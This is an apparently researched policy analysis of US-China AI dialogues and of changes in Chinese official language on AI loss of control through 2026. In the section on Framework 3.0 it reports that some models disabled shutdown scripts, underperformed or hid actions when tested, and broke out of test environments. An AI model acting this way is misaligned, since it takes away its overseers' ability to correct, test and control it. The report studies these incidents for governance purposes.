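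American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI six months after the Woodside summit. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement, as observers had expected. The Chinese delegates pressed the Americans to loosen limits on technology exports and proposed joint research. China also wanted the United Nations to have a larger role in writing rules for AI. Three weeks after the meeting, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, said the United States wanted to continue the talks, and that the two sides could tell each other how they keep advanced systems in line with human values.

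The two governments held no second meeting after Geneva. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes this to the choice of staff. Generalists from the State Department and the National Security Council (NSC) ran the American side, and after the change of president the talks lapsed and the State Department envoy's post disappeared. The change of president cannot be the whole explanation, because Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva without holding another round. AI Safety in China's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the understanding on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi reached in Lima. The dates are consistent with that, but aides preparing the summit could have drafted the understanding without Geneva, and it probably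 required neither government to give anything up.

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced the new dialogue as a formal outcome. Washington issued no matching statement, but Treasury Secretary Bessent called the talks one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

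The talks began after about eighteen weeks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported them on 21 September. Three days later, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held a first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. That round also covered tariff cuts, new boards of trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement. People on the Chinese negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account, that time had been very short and that both countries would leave specific problems to November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints the post.

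The main outcome in September was an agreement to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. According to Yuyuan Tantian's post, the two sides still had to settle which incidents count, how quickly a government must report them, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel. In December, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, was still urging the two governments to agree on what an AI accident is.

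### Did the November round take place?

In late October, the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 6 November, Vice Premier He and Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke by video with the US trade representative. AI does not appear in the official Chinese summary of the call, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent spoke publicly about sharing testing methods and setting up the channel, and The Straits Times linked the new dialogue to Shenzhen.

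Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but neither side put this in a written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Bessent and He do not seem to have held their own meeting on AI there.

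UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said that both governments had confirmed a round for 27 November and that their teams had been settling the agenda and participants in person and online. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next round for that month. No account of a meeting on the 27th seems to have appeared by 4 December. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a December article based on South China Morning Post reporting, describes the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear.

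The two governments may have met quietly, but a postponement looks more likely because they had publicised the September round within days. Trade could be the reason. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. There is no evidence that the tariff disrupted the AI talks, but the same two men were responsible for both. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

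### Two days, and one man at every summit

The Geneva talks lasted one day and the September dialogue lasted part of another, so confirmed formal talks took up at most two of about 1,100 days. The five summits add little time, because the presidents also had trade, Taiwan and other business to discuss. If they spent half an hour on AI at each summit (an invented figure), the total would be two and a half hours.

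No official is publicly known to have attended both formal meetings. Reports of the September round name only the two delegation leaders, so a junior Chinese official could have attended both without it being reported. Bessent and He Lifeng know each other well from trade talks but have led only one confirmed session on AI. Xi is the only person in the log who took part throughout, attending all five summits, first with Biden and then with Trump.

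The two governments also changed who was responsible for the talks. In Geneva, the NSC's senior director for technology and an acting special envoy led for Washington, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing. By September 2026, the officials in charge of trade were also responsible for AI. Asia Society observes that where a government places the dialogue reflects how it thinks about the problem. By that measure, Beijing treated AI risk first as a matter of relations with America and then as one of economics. It did not put its arms control department in the lead either time.

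### The unofficial log

Unofficial contact has been much more frequent. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts twelve series of unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The count includes talks with Europeans, so it overstates contact with Americans.

| Meetings | Dates | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua talks | Since October 2019 | Scholars and former officials |
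| International Dialogues on AI Safety | October 2023, March 2024, September 2024, July 2025 | Leading AI scientists, scholars and company researchers |
| Talks in Thailand on military AI | 2024 | Former US officials, Chinese experts |
| An American group's visit to Shanghai and Beijing | Six days in April 2026 | Chinese researchers, officials and people from industry |
| Semi-official talks in Beijing | 25 August 2026 | Chinese agencies and think tanks, Americans including Asia Society staff |

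Of these, the International Dialogues on AI Safety were the most like Pugwash. Scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, met near Oxford and then in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

Many of the same people have returned to the unofficial meetings several times, unlike the official ones. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was the founding chair of the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese side of the Brookings series, and she signed the scientists' Beijing statement. In February 2026, she called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to AI Safety in China. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, of the same Tsinghua centre, published proposals for the official dialogue in the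 days before it was announced.

Only the last two rows of this log clearly include serving officials, and AI was one of several topics at the August talks. Retired officials such as Fu can reach former colleagues, but it is not known whom she briefed or what they thought of the briefings.

### Who could act on what they learned?

Whether an idea from a meeting becomes policy depends partly on the authority of the person who heard it. In both governments, the people who know how to test AI models are mostly not the people who can make decisions about them, a problem Asia Society calls an expertise–authority gap.

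In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let it examine their systems, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. It would also be an awkward partner for Beijing because it assesses Chinese companies' models. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but as an intelligence service it is unlikely to be included in early talks with China. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers since April 2024. Asia Society suggests that technical exchanges might most easily begin with these dangers, since neither country wants other states or groups to learn how to build nuclear or radiological weapons.

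Trump listens to Bessent, who has authority over the trade talks, but the Treasury has little experience with AI and Bessent's staff is small. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most powerful models before release. The order focuses on cyberattacks, and the benchmark used to decide which models it covers is secret. Both could leave Bessent with less to exchange when he offers to share testing methods.

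In Beijing, the internet regulator, the industry, science and foreign ministries, the economic planners, the police, the security service and the army all have a stake in AI. CnAISDA, a network of technical institutes, is also emerging. None has a clear mandate to judge the risks of the most advanced models.

Dialogue may fully persuade the people who take part without leading either government to act. Suppose an evaluator at CAISI and an engineer at a CnAISDA institute spend a week testing the same model, and both become convinced that it conceals what it is doing. The American writes a report, but she cannot delay the model's release, and her director has to compete with several larger agencies for a place at the talks. The Chinese engineer tells the head of his institute, who must interest a ministry, which must then get the attention of a vice premier who is busy with tariffs.

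He Lifeng's rank is an advantage because, as a vice premier and Politburo member, he can take an idea to Xi directly. In the climate case, though, the idea passed through Xie Zhenhua, a negotiator who had spent years on the subject and could ask a specialist for a graph. Nobody is publicly known to have that role for AI.

Scientists do reach China's top leaders by other routes. The computer scientist Gao Wen lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018 and now sits on a national AI advisory committee. At a forum in Hong Kong, according to The Free Press Journal, he rejected calls from American executives to slow AI down and said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a concern close to the idea of loss of control.

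### What happens when people leave

American staff change more often than Chinese staff, and not only after elections. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. In June, administration officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the executive order into effect.

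The government's main technical body lost its leader within a week, for political reasons, which weakens part of Asia Society's argument about Geneva. If that channel lapsed because generalists staffed it, a channel run by technical experts should last longer. Technical knowledge would make talks more useful but would not necessarily keep them going.

Chinese officials tend to stay in their posts longer than American ones, which should help them remember what they hear. But the foreign ministry ran the 2024 Geneva talks, and He's trade team ran the next ones. Anything the diplomats learned in Geneva had to reach the trade team through memos, if it reached them at all.

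### What veterans of the talks expect

In Kimmel's poll, which ChinaTalk published shortly before the September summit, the seven former US officials were more pessimistic than the six participants in unofficial talks about what a government dialogue could achieve. When Kimmel combined the 1-to-5 scores for feasibility and value, four topics scored highest: AI's role in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and renewed discussions on nuclear risk. He thinks the first three rank highly because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. Loss of control is not among the four, though we would learn more from a change of view on it.

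The former officials may be gloomier because they have seen agreements fail. For example, in 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. The agreement did not last, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The groups may also differ because people who think dialogue is pointless are unlikely to volunteer for unofficial talks.

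With only seven former officials in the sample, one person's rating can noticeably change an average. If six of them rate a topic 3 for feasibility, the seventh can move the average from 2.7 to 3.3 by rating it 5 instead of 1. Kimmel also asked only what governments could achieve together, so the answers provide little evidence about whether any Chinese official has changed his mind.

### Proposals for a standing dialogue

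Several Chinese experts want regular talks on narrow subjects. Xiao calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposes technical exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises based on hypothetical AI incidents, and discussions of terminology. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both sides to exchange testing methods and incident reports, and warns that China would refuse to be "folded passively" into rules the United States wrote alone. Sun wants to start from the understanding on nuclear weapons, work out in detail what it requires, and bring in other nuclear powers.

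Asia Society expects a process with several layers that lasts at least one to two years. Expert bodies would compare how they test models, security officials and diplomats would supervise, and small confidence-building measures would begin with cyber and biological misuse. Asia Society includes loss of control only in its most optimistic scenario. Kimmel suggests a working group on weapons threats that starts with easy forms of information sharing. He would also ask companies and scientists for public comments, as Washington did when it planned the new board of trade. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the natural next subject after an incident channel is what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

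Only some of these ideas would give officials contact that might change their beliefs. Duty officers would use their channel for warnings, with little time for argument. Technical exchanges and exercises would bring the same specialists together repeatedly to look at the same evidence. The incident reports could also help if both sides studied them together, because a real case would be harder to dismiss than a laboratory test.

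### Does this count as sustained?

Official contact on AI does not count as sustained dialogue. A reasonable minimum would be the same group of people meeting at least once a year for several years, with AI risk as the main subject. The two governments held their second formal meeting on AI 28 months after their first. By comparison, Pugwash held twelve conferences in under seven years, and Chinese scientists spent long periods at American laboratories learning how to guard nuclear material. The November round, if it took place, would make the average gap much shorter, but it would be only the third.

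The official meetings also satisfied few of Checkel's conditions for persuasion. The Chinese delegation went to Geneva with demands about export controls, and the agenda in New York included tariffs as well as AI. Kimmel recommends leaving export controls to the economic channels, but the AI dialogue now takes place within one of those channels.

The unofficial contact also counts as sustained by the same standard. The Brookings–Tsinghua series is in its eighth year, and the scientists met four times in less than two years. Participants were often specialists talking privately with other specialists, a setting close to the one in which Soviet physicists changed their minds about missile defence. But several of those physicists held senior posts in the Soviet system and advised its leaders. Some of the Chinese participants in the AI meetings, such as Yao and Fu, are eminent enough to do the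 same, but there is no public record of any of them telling a Chinese leader about something they had learned there.

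## How has Chinese official language on AI risk changed since 2023?

Before 2023, Chinese officials asked for AI to be "controllable". They now describe specific ways people could lose control of it, and Xi Jinping talks about the danger himself. But some of the language that sounds new is older, and many official texts from the same years barely mention the danger.

### What officials said before 2023

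In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, promised in a national AI plan to keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控). Xi repeated the phrase in October 2018, at the Politburo session where Gao Wen lectured. In 2019, an expert committee under the science ministry published eight principles for responsible AI. One was that AI should be safe and controllable, and another was to keep researching the risks of more advanced systems.

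The same committee's ethical norms of September 2021 went further, giving people the right to stop an AI system at any time and calling for AI to always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). Xi said almost exactly this to Trump in Shenzhen five years later, so the phrase is poor evidence of new thinking.

"Controllable" can also have a meaning largely unrelated to accidents. In Chinese technology policy, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) means that China controls a technology itself, without depending on foreign suppliers. A domestic chip can be controllable in this sense regardless of how the AI running on it behaves. The earlier texts did not explain how people might lose control.

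### What was new at each step

The table's last column shows whether a text named a new risk, came from a higher-ranking speaker or was a new kind of document.

| Date | Speaker or text | Audience | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | UN Security Council | Risk: AI as a "runaway wild horse" |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, foreign ministry | Foreign governments | Document: China's own proposals for governing AI worldwide |
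| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at a British summit | Document: a text shared with Washington on catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
| July 2024 | Resolution of the party's Central Committee | Party and state officials | Document: a party decision to set up AI safety oversight |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Chinese regulators and companies | Risk: future AI that competes with humans for control |
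| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | World Economic Forum, Davos | Rank: one of China's top seven officials |
| April 2025 | Xi, at a Politburo study session | Party leaders | Measures: monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Rank: China's second-ranking leader on human control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Chinese regulators and companies | Risk: a sudden leap in AI's intelligence |
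| May 2026 | Xie Feng, ambassador to the United States | Americans, before the Beijing summit | An image: check the brakes before setting off |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents, from three agencies | Chinese developers | Document: a policy with duties for developers that names "operational loss of control" |
| July 2026 | Xi, at the World AI Conference | Foreign and Chinese guests | Rank: China's leader on forestalling loss of control |
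| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Chinese regulators and companies | Risk: AI that improves itself, and models that deceive testers |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal | Party members | Risk: an "intelligence explosion" that threatens human survival |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi, to Trump in Shenzhen | The US president | No new risk: Xi asks again for human control |

### From a possibility to a list of incidents

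The descriptions of the danger have changed most in three documents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, identifies it as the first Chinese framework with an explicit scenario for future loss of control. The framework does not rule out that AI might one day obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

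The framework's second version, a year later, said that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). A later expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle refers to risks to human survival and development. The Carnegie Endowment considers the framework a useful sign of how China's AI policy community is thinking, and possibly a preview of technical standards, but notes that it is not binding.

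TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. By then the drafters could describe things that models had already done. A boxed passage in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), based on industry reports, covers three kinds of behaviour:

- Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script and carried on with their task.
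- Some noticed that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of a test environment and into real systems outside it to improve their scores.

The last item resembles the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though the drafters name no company. They also warn that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people may fail to foresee or control the speed and direction of its development. They call for research into shared rules for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险).

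This is a larger change than another speech about human control would have been, because a ministry can dismiss self-aware machines as science fiction more easily than it can dismiss something a model has already done.

The drafters' favourite word for these risks, *shikong* (失控), covers much more than the danger that worries Yoshua Bengio. They use it in the section on robots for a single machine that goes out of control in a warehouse or a drone swarm, and in the principles for the behaviour of AI agents. The May 2026 policy has the same narrow focus. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the regulator, the economic planners and the industry ministry required developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. An agent that deletes a customer's files is out of control in the everyday sense, but loss of control in the stronger sense begins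 only when its operators can't switch it off and restore the files. Counting how often *shikong* appears in Chinese documents will therefore exaggerate how worried officials are about the stronger kind.

Officials now also use the word for events that fall between the two. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. Concordia AI headlined its next briefing with the regulator's warnings about loss of control and the combination of AI and biology.

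### Who says it, and to whom

Some of the most vivid language came before official talks on AI. In July 2023, four months before Biden and Xi agreed to hold them, Zhang Jun told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for governments to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI was looking for signs that China would cooperate, so the collection is useful for dates and wording but not for judging how typical the statements are.

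The speakers became more senior over the next three years. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) made Ding's Davos speech one of its main stories because of his rank. Ding warned that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The warning was about rivalry between governments, so it does not show that he thinks an AI system might act against its makers.

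Premier Li Qiang argued at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It was his second year running at the conference, which nobody of his rank had attended before 2024. In June 2026, he warned in Dalian that people could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), although that is an AI-generated summary. A month later, Xi attended the Shanghai conference for the first time and called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

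Chinese politics relies on set phrases, known as *tifa* (提法), which lower officials repeat once a leader has used them. In Shanghai, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to strengthen the line of security, prevent abuse and keep AI always under human control. TC260 used almost the same sentence in its principles two months later. Xi had already called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response at the Politburo session of April 2025. The day after the third framework appeared, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

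The speech, the framework and the press conference are therefore not three independent signs of concern. If a hundred ministries and provinces copied Xi's sentence into their plans next year, we would learn only that they had read the speech. The leader's own wording and anything lower officials add to it matter much more. The boxed passage about deceptive models is such an addition, so it is more informative than the principle above it.

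Most of the senior speeches in the table had foreigners in the audience. An official who has been persuaded should make the same argument at home, so texts for Chinese readers deserve more weight. The best of these is the *Qiushi* article, which appeared four days before Trump spoke about his meeting with Xi. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, some Chinese readers took 智能爆发 to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some people may read the article as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. The article also did not call for anyone to slow down.

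Party newspapers have printed scientists' warnings too. In an interview with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should come first in any work on superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains excerpts in English under the words "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views are not necessarily those of the newspaper. Zeng had signed an American open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the largest models, so the interview shows only that editors were willing to print an opinion he already held.

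Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave officials at home a different picture. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that his essay, published the day before the third framework, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to China's political regime. He also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. This fear of Americans having powerful AI long predates worries that they could lose control of it.

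AI Safety in China reports that, in an interview before the Beijing summit, Ambassador Xie Feng suggested that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off" and engage in a "race to the top" on safety. The image is friendlier than Ding's rhino and easy to misread as a plea for caution. It fits a government that wants tests before release but has no wish to slow down, since a driver who has checked the brakes can still drive fast.

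### Safety or security?

The third framework contains a principle that officials repeat constantly: 坚持发展和安全并重. There are two good translations:

1. "Give equal weight to development and safety."
2. "Give equal weight to development and security."

An American engineer who reads the first version will think of a company deciding whether to delay a model until it passes its tests. The second version expresses a general party doctrine of balancing economic growth against threats to the country and to the party's own rule. That doctrine applies to grain and energy as much as to AI, and a censor could follow it by removing political criticism from a chatbot's answers. The Chinese sentence allows both readings, and the ambiguity may be deliberate.

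Context sometimes shows whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". TC260's English name uses "Cybersecurity" and the English title of its framework uses "Safety", but the Chinese word is *anquan* in both. In 国家安全, "national security", it clearly means security. The meaning is less clear when the word stands alone, as it often does in leaders' speeches. ETV Bharat reported that Guo put equal emphasis on development and security, though he was answering a question about American researchers who fear that AI will kill people.

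News outlets also reported Xi's remarks in Shenzhen differently. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says he asked the two countries to guard against AI's "safety risks", while Rediff (2026) says "security risks". Both credit Xinhua, the state news agency. The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), a Reuters report, also uses "safety".

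An American official who reads only the first version might conclude that Xi shares her worry about models that resist shutdown, and propose that the two governments compare shutdown tests. If Xi's staff had mostly been thinking about attacks on Chinese networks, they would arrive with a complaint about American hacking tools. Each delegation would have prepared properly for the version it read. The rest of Xi's sentence, about human control, makes the first reading more plausible but does not rule out the second.

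Translators can avoid choosing between "safe" and "secure" by using both. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) translates the old slogan as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", which is clumsy but more faithful than picking one.

### Development first

The sentence in the third framework that calls for equal weight also describes innovation in AI as the "first priority" (第一要务). The framework also classes foreign export controls as a risk inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, notes that the Chinese list includes everything in American discussions of catastrophe as well as threats to ideology and cultural diversity. It concludes that the Chinese concern is technology escaping the order of state and society, whereas the American concern is technology escaping humans. The boxed passage describes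 models escaping their testers, so this contrast is too simple. But loss of control is one entry in a long list, and Chinese officials have reasons to care more about several of the others.

Researchers at a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report on AI safety that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might escape control. They gave the risk a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The report seems to date from late 2025, within months of the second framework, so the think tank was playing down the danger at about the time the standards committee was describing it more sharply.

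Ranking risks by how soon they are likely to arrive will always put loss of control near the bottom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loss of control has a 1 per cent chance of happening within ten years and would do a thousand times as much harm as a wave of AI fraud that is certain to come. Its expected harm is ten times that of the fraud, but a planner who looks only at likelihood would deal with the fraud first. The think tank could therefore hold its position and still take loss of control seriously in principle. That position is harder to reconcile with the idea that officials already saw loss of control as urgent, at least before the incidents of 2026.

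Other texts from that autumn leave the subject out. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes guidelines that TC260 issued on 22 September 2025 for emergencies involving AI. The guidelines do not explicitly address risks from the most advanced models, although the same committee had just made preventing loss of control a principle. Official language on catastrophic misuse has also been patchy. A revision of existing cybersecurity legislation mentioned AI but did not deal with specific dangers such as its use in cyberattacks. The government's white paper on arms control warned that AI could make chemicals with both civilian and military uses more dangerous, but did not mention biological weapons or hacking in connection with AI.

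Chinese officials also decline terms that Americans propose. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's reply that China respected the American choice. Xi's remarks at the White House, as reported by the Russian state agency Sputnik, refer to artificial intelligence throughout. He told Trump that the two countries should prevent its misuse and keep it under human control.

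### How much the two countries already agreed

The best systematic comparison of official language predates most entries in the table. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 American and Chinese documents in April 2024, mostly from 2023 or later. These included government policies, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages tagged each document line by line for the kinds of risk and governance it described. They then graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak, with two authors grading each case separately and discussing any disagreement.

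The study found at least moderate overlap between the two countries in every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak. Overlap was strong on transparency, for example. The American standards agency treats openness about how a system works as the basis of accountability, and a Chinese safety standard requires companies to disclose certain information about their models. Both countries were also concerned about unreliable systems. Agreement on these points is useful, but a company can make its chatbot transparent and reliable without anyone considering the risk of losing control of AI.

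The method had weaknesses. Siddiqui and colleagues used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones and did not calculate how often their coders agreed. Many of the texts came from companies rather than the government, and two were widely discussed proposals for a Chinese AI law, not enacted law. Much of the evidence for the American position came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later rescinded.

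The study is especially helpful here because it leaves out international declarations such as Bletchley to focus on what each government tells its own people. On that evidence, the two countries already described many ordinary risks of AI in similar ways before their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The study cannot show how their language has changed since, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the three frameworks included.

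### Liu Chong's common terms

On 30 September 2026, days after Xi left Washington, newspapers reported that Liu Chong wanted China and the United States to agree on what terms for AI risk mean. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security. Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* describes Liu's proposal in detail, drawing on the South China Morning Post.

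Liu argued that the dialogue should begin with a shared understanding of new risks and build trust from there. He was against fixing abstract red lines, because the technology changes too fast for anyone to say where safety ends and danger begins. He preferred a system in which the response grows with the risk. Neither country would have to share its models' parameters or adopt the other's industrial policy, and competition could continue or get worse. They would need common answers to questions such as these:

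- How much can an AI system do on its own before its autonomy counts as dangerous?
- Which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a security incident?
- At what point should a developer slow down or stop training?

The two governments already faced the second question when they set up their incident channel. The third goes further than Xi has in public. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, while Liu's question assumes that somebody may have to stop building AI to keep it under control. This is unusual from an institute so close to the security ministry, since the minister's own essay had focused on threats from American models.

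The proposal is also partly tactical, because Chinese companies, many of which publish their models, would have less to disclose and more to gain than American ones. Liu wanted American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, on the grounds that most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. He also thought mature safety tools should become public goods, and he objected to a few leading companies deciding how the world governs AI.

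CICIR had done some of the preparation. Its essay, published on the day Trump arrived in Beijing in May, cited the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's Mythos and warned that loss of control over AI could cause crises in nuclear, biological, financial and other fields, according to AI Safety in China. It said that only China and the United States could lead the world towards a way of governing AI.

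Private experts had been working for years on what Liu was asking for. In a collection of essays from June 2026, the Tsinghua centre counts fourteen rounds of its dialogue with Brookings and three reports on AI terms from each side. Liu went further than comparing definitions by asking the two governments to choose a threshold, which would oblige them to act once a model crossed it.

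## Did the talks cause the change in Chinese language?

Chinese officials began to describe loss of control in more detail during the same three years that Americans and Chinese were meeting to discuss it. We can use process tracing to test whether the meetings were the reason, by checking whether each step that a causal claim implies appears in the record, in the right order. If the talks changed the language, the record should show that the talks came before the new wording, that participants reached the officials who write the texts, and that the new wording resembles what the participants discussed. The record must also fit this explanation better than it fits the alternatives.

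### Ten steps between two meetings

Fifteen speeches and documents mark the main steps in Chinese official language between July 2023 and November 2026. Three came before the two governments' first formal AI meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Ten came between that meeting and the second, in September 2026, and two came after. The 28 months between the meetings make up 70 per cent of the period and contain two-thirds of the steps, which is about what we would expect if the meetings made no difference. But fifteen items chosen by hand are weak evidence, and some mattered more than others.

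China's leaders had taken up AI risk before they agreed to any talks. According to The Hindu's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures*, a meeting headed by Xi on 30 May 2023, more than five months before he and Biden met at Woodside, called for better security governance of data and AI. That call appeared in the same sentence as one for officials to safeguard political security, so the leaders may have been thinking more about chatbots that criticise the party than about AI that escapes its operators' control.

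The best argument that the Geneva talks caused the change is that it came soon after them. The Central Committee decided in July 2024 to set up AI safety oversight, and TC260 published its first framework in September. By the Chinese government's account, the internet regulator, which oversees TC260, was one of several agencies that joined the foreign ministry in Geneva, so a delegate could have brought ideas straight back. But the Chinese side pressed the Americans on export controls in Geneva, and TC260's drafters presented their work as a way to carry out China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which dates from seven months before the talks.

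The changes in Chinese language in early 2025 are harder to credit to official talks. Concordia AI records that in January TC260 published a draft plan for 24 standards, including new ones on loss of control. Ding Xuexiang gave his warning at Davos the same month. On 25 February, the government replaced its 2005 emergency plan with one that lists AI among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo study session on a "safer China", Xi treated AI as a matter of public security, like food and drug safety. These changes came at least eight months after the Geneva meeting. The United States had just changed presidents, and the two governments had announced no second round. That autumn, Xi told Trump in South Korea that the two countries had good prospects for cooperation in AI, but Concordia AI noted that the American side did not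 acknowledge discussing it.

In July 2026, Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control over AI, two months after he and Trump agreed to resume talks and two months before the talks began. He therefore could not have learned anything from the talks, though the prospect of them may have given his speechwriters a reason to address the subject.

Only the *Qiushi* article and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen came after the September round. In *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), Ambassador Xie Feng says the next round will help to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and mentions the channel for incidents. Neither topic is an obvious source for an article about an intelligence explosion.

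The timing tells us much less about unofficial contact, which continued throughout. Testing that route means following particular people.

### The professor who briefed the Politburo

Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on 25 April 2025. The session was the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the official summary by CSET, a centre at Georgetown University. Xinhua (2025) reported that Zheng gave a presentation and made suggestions, but gave no details of either. In his remarks, Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented".

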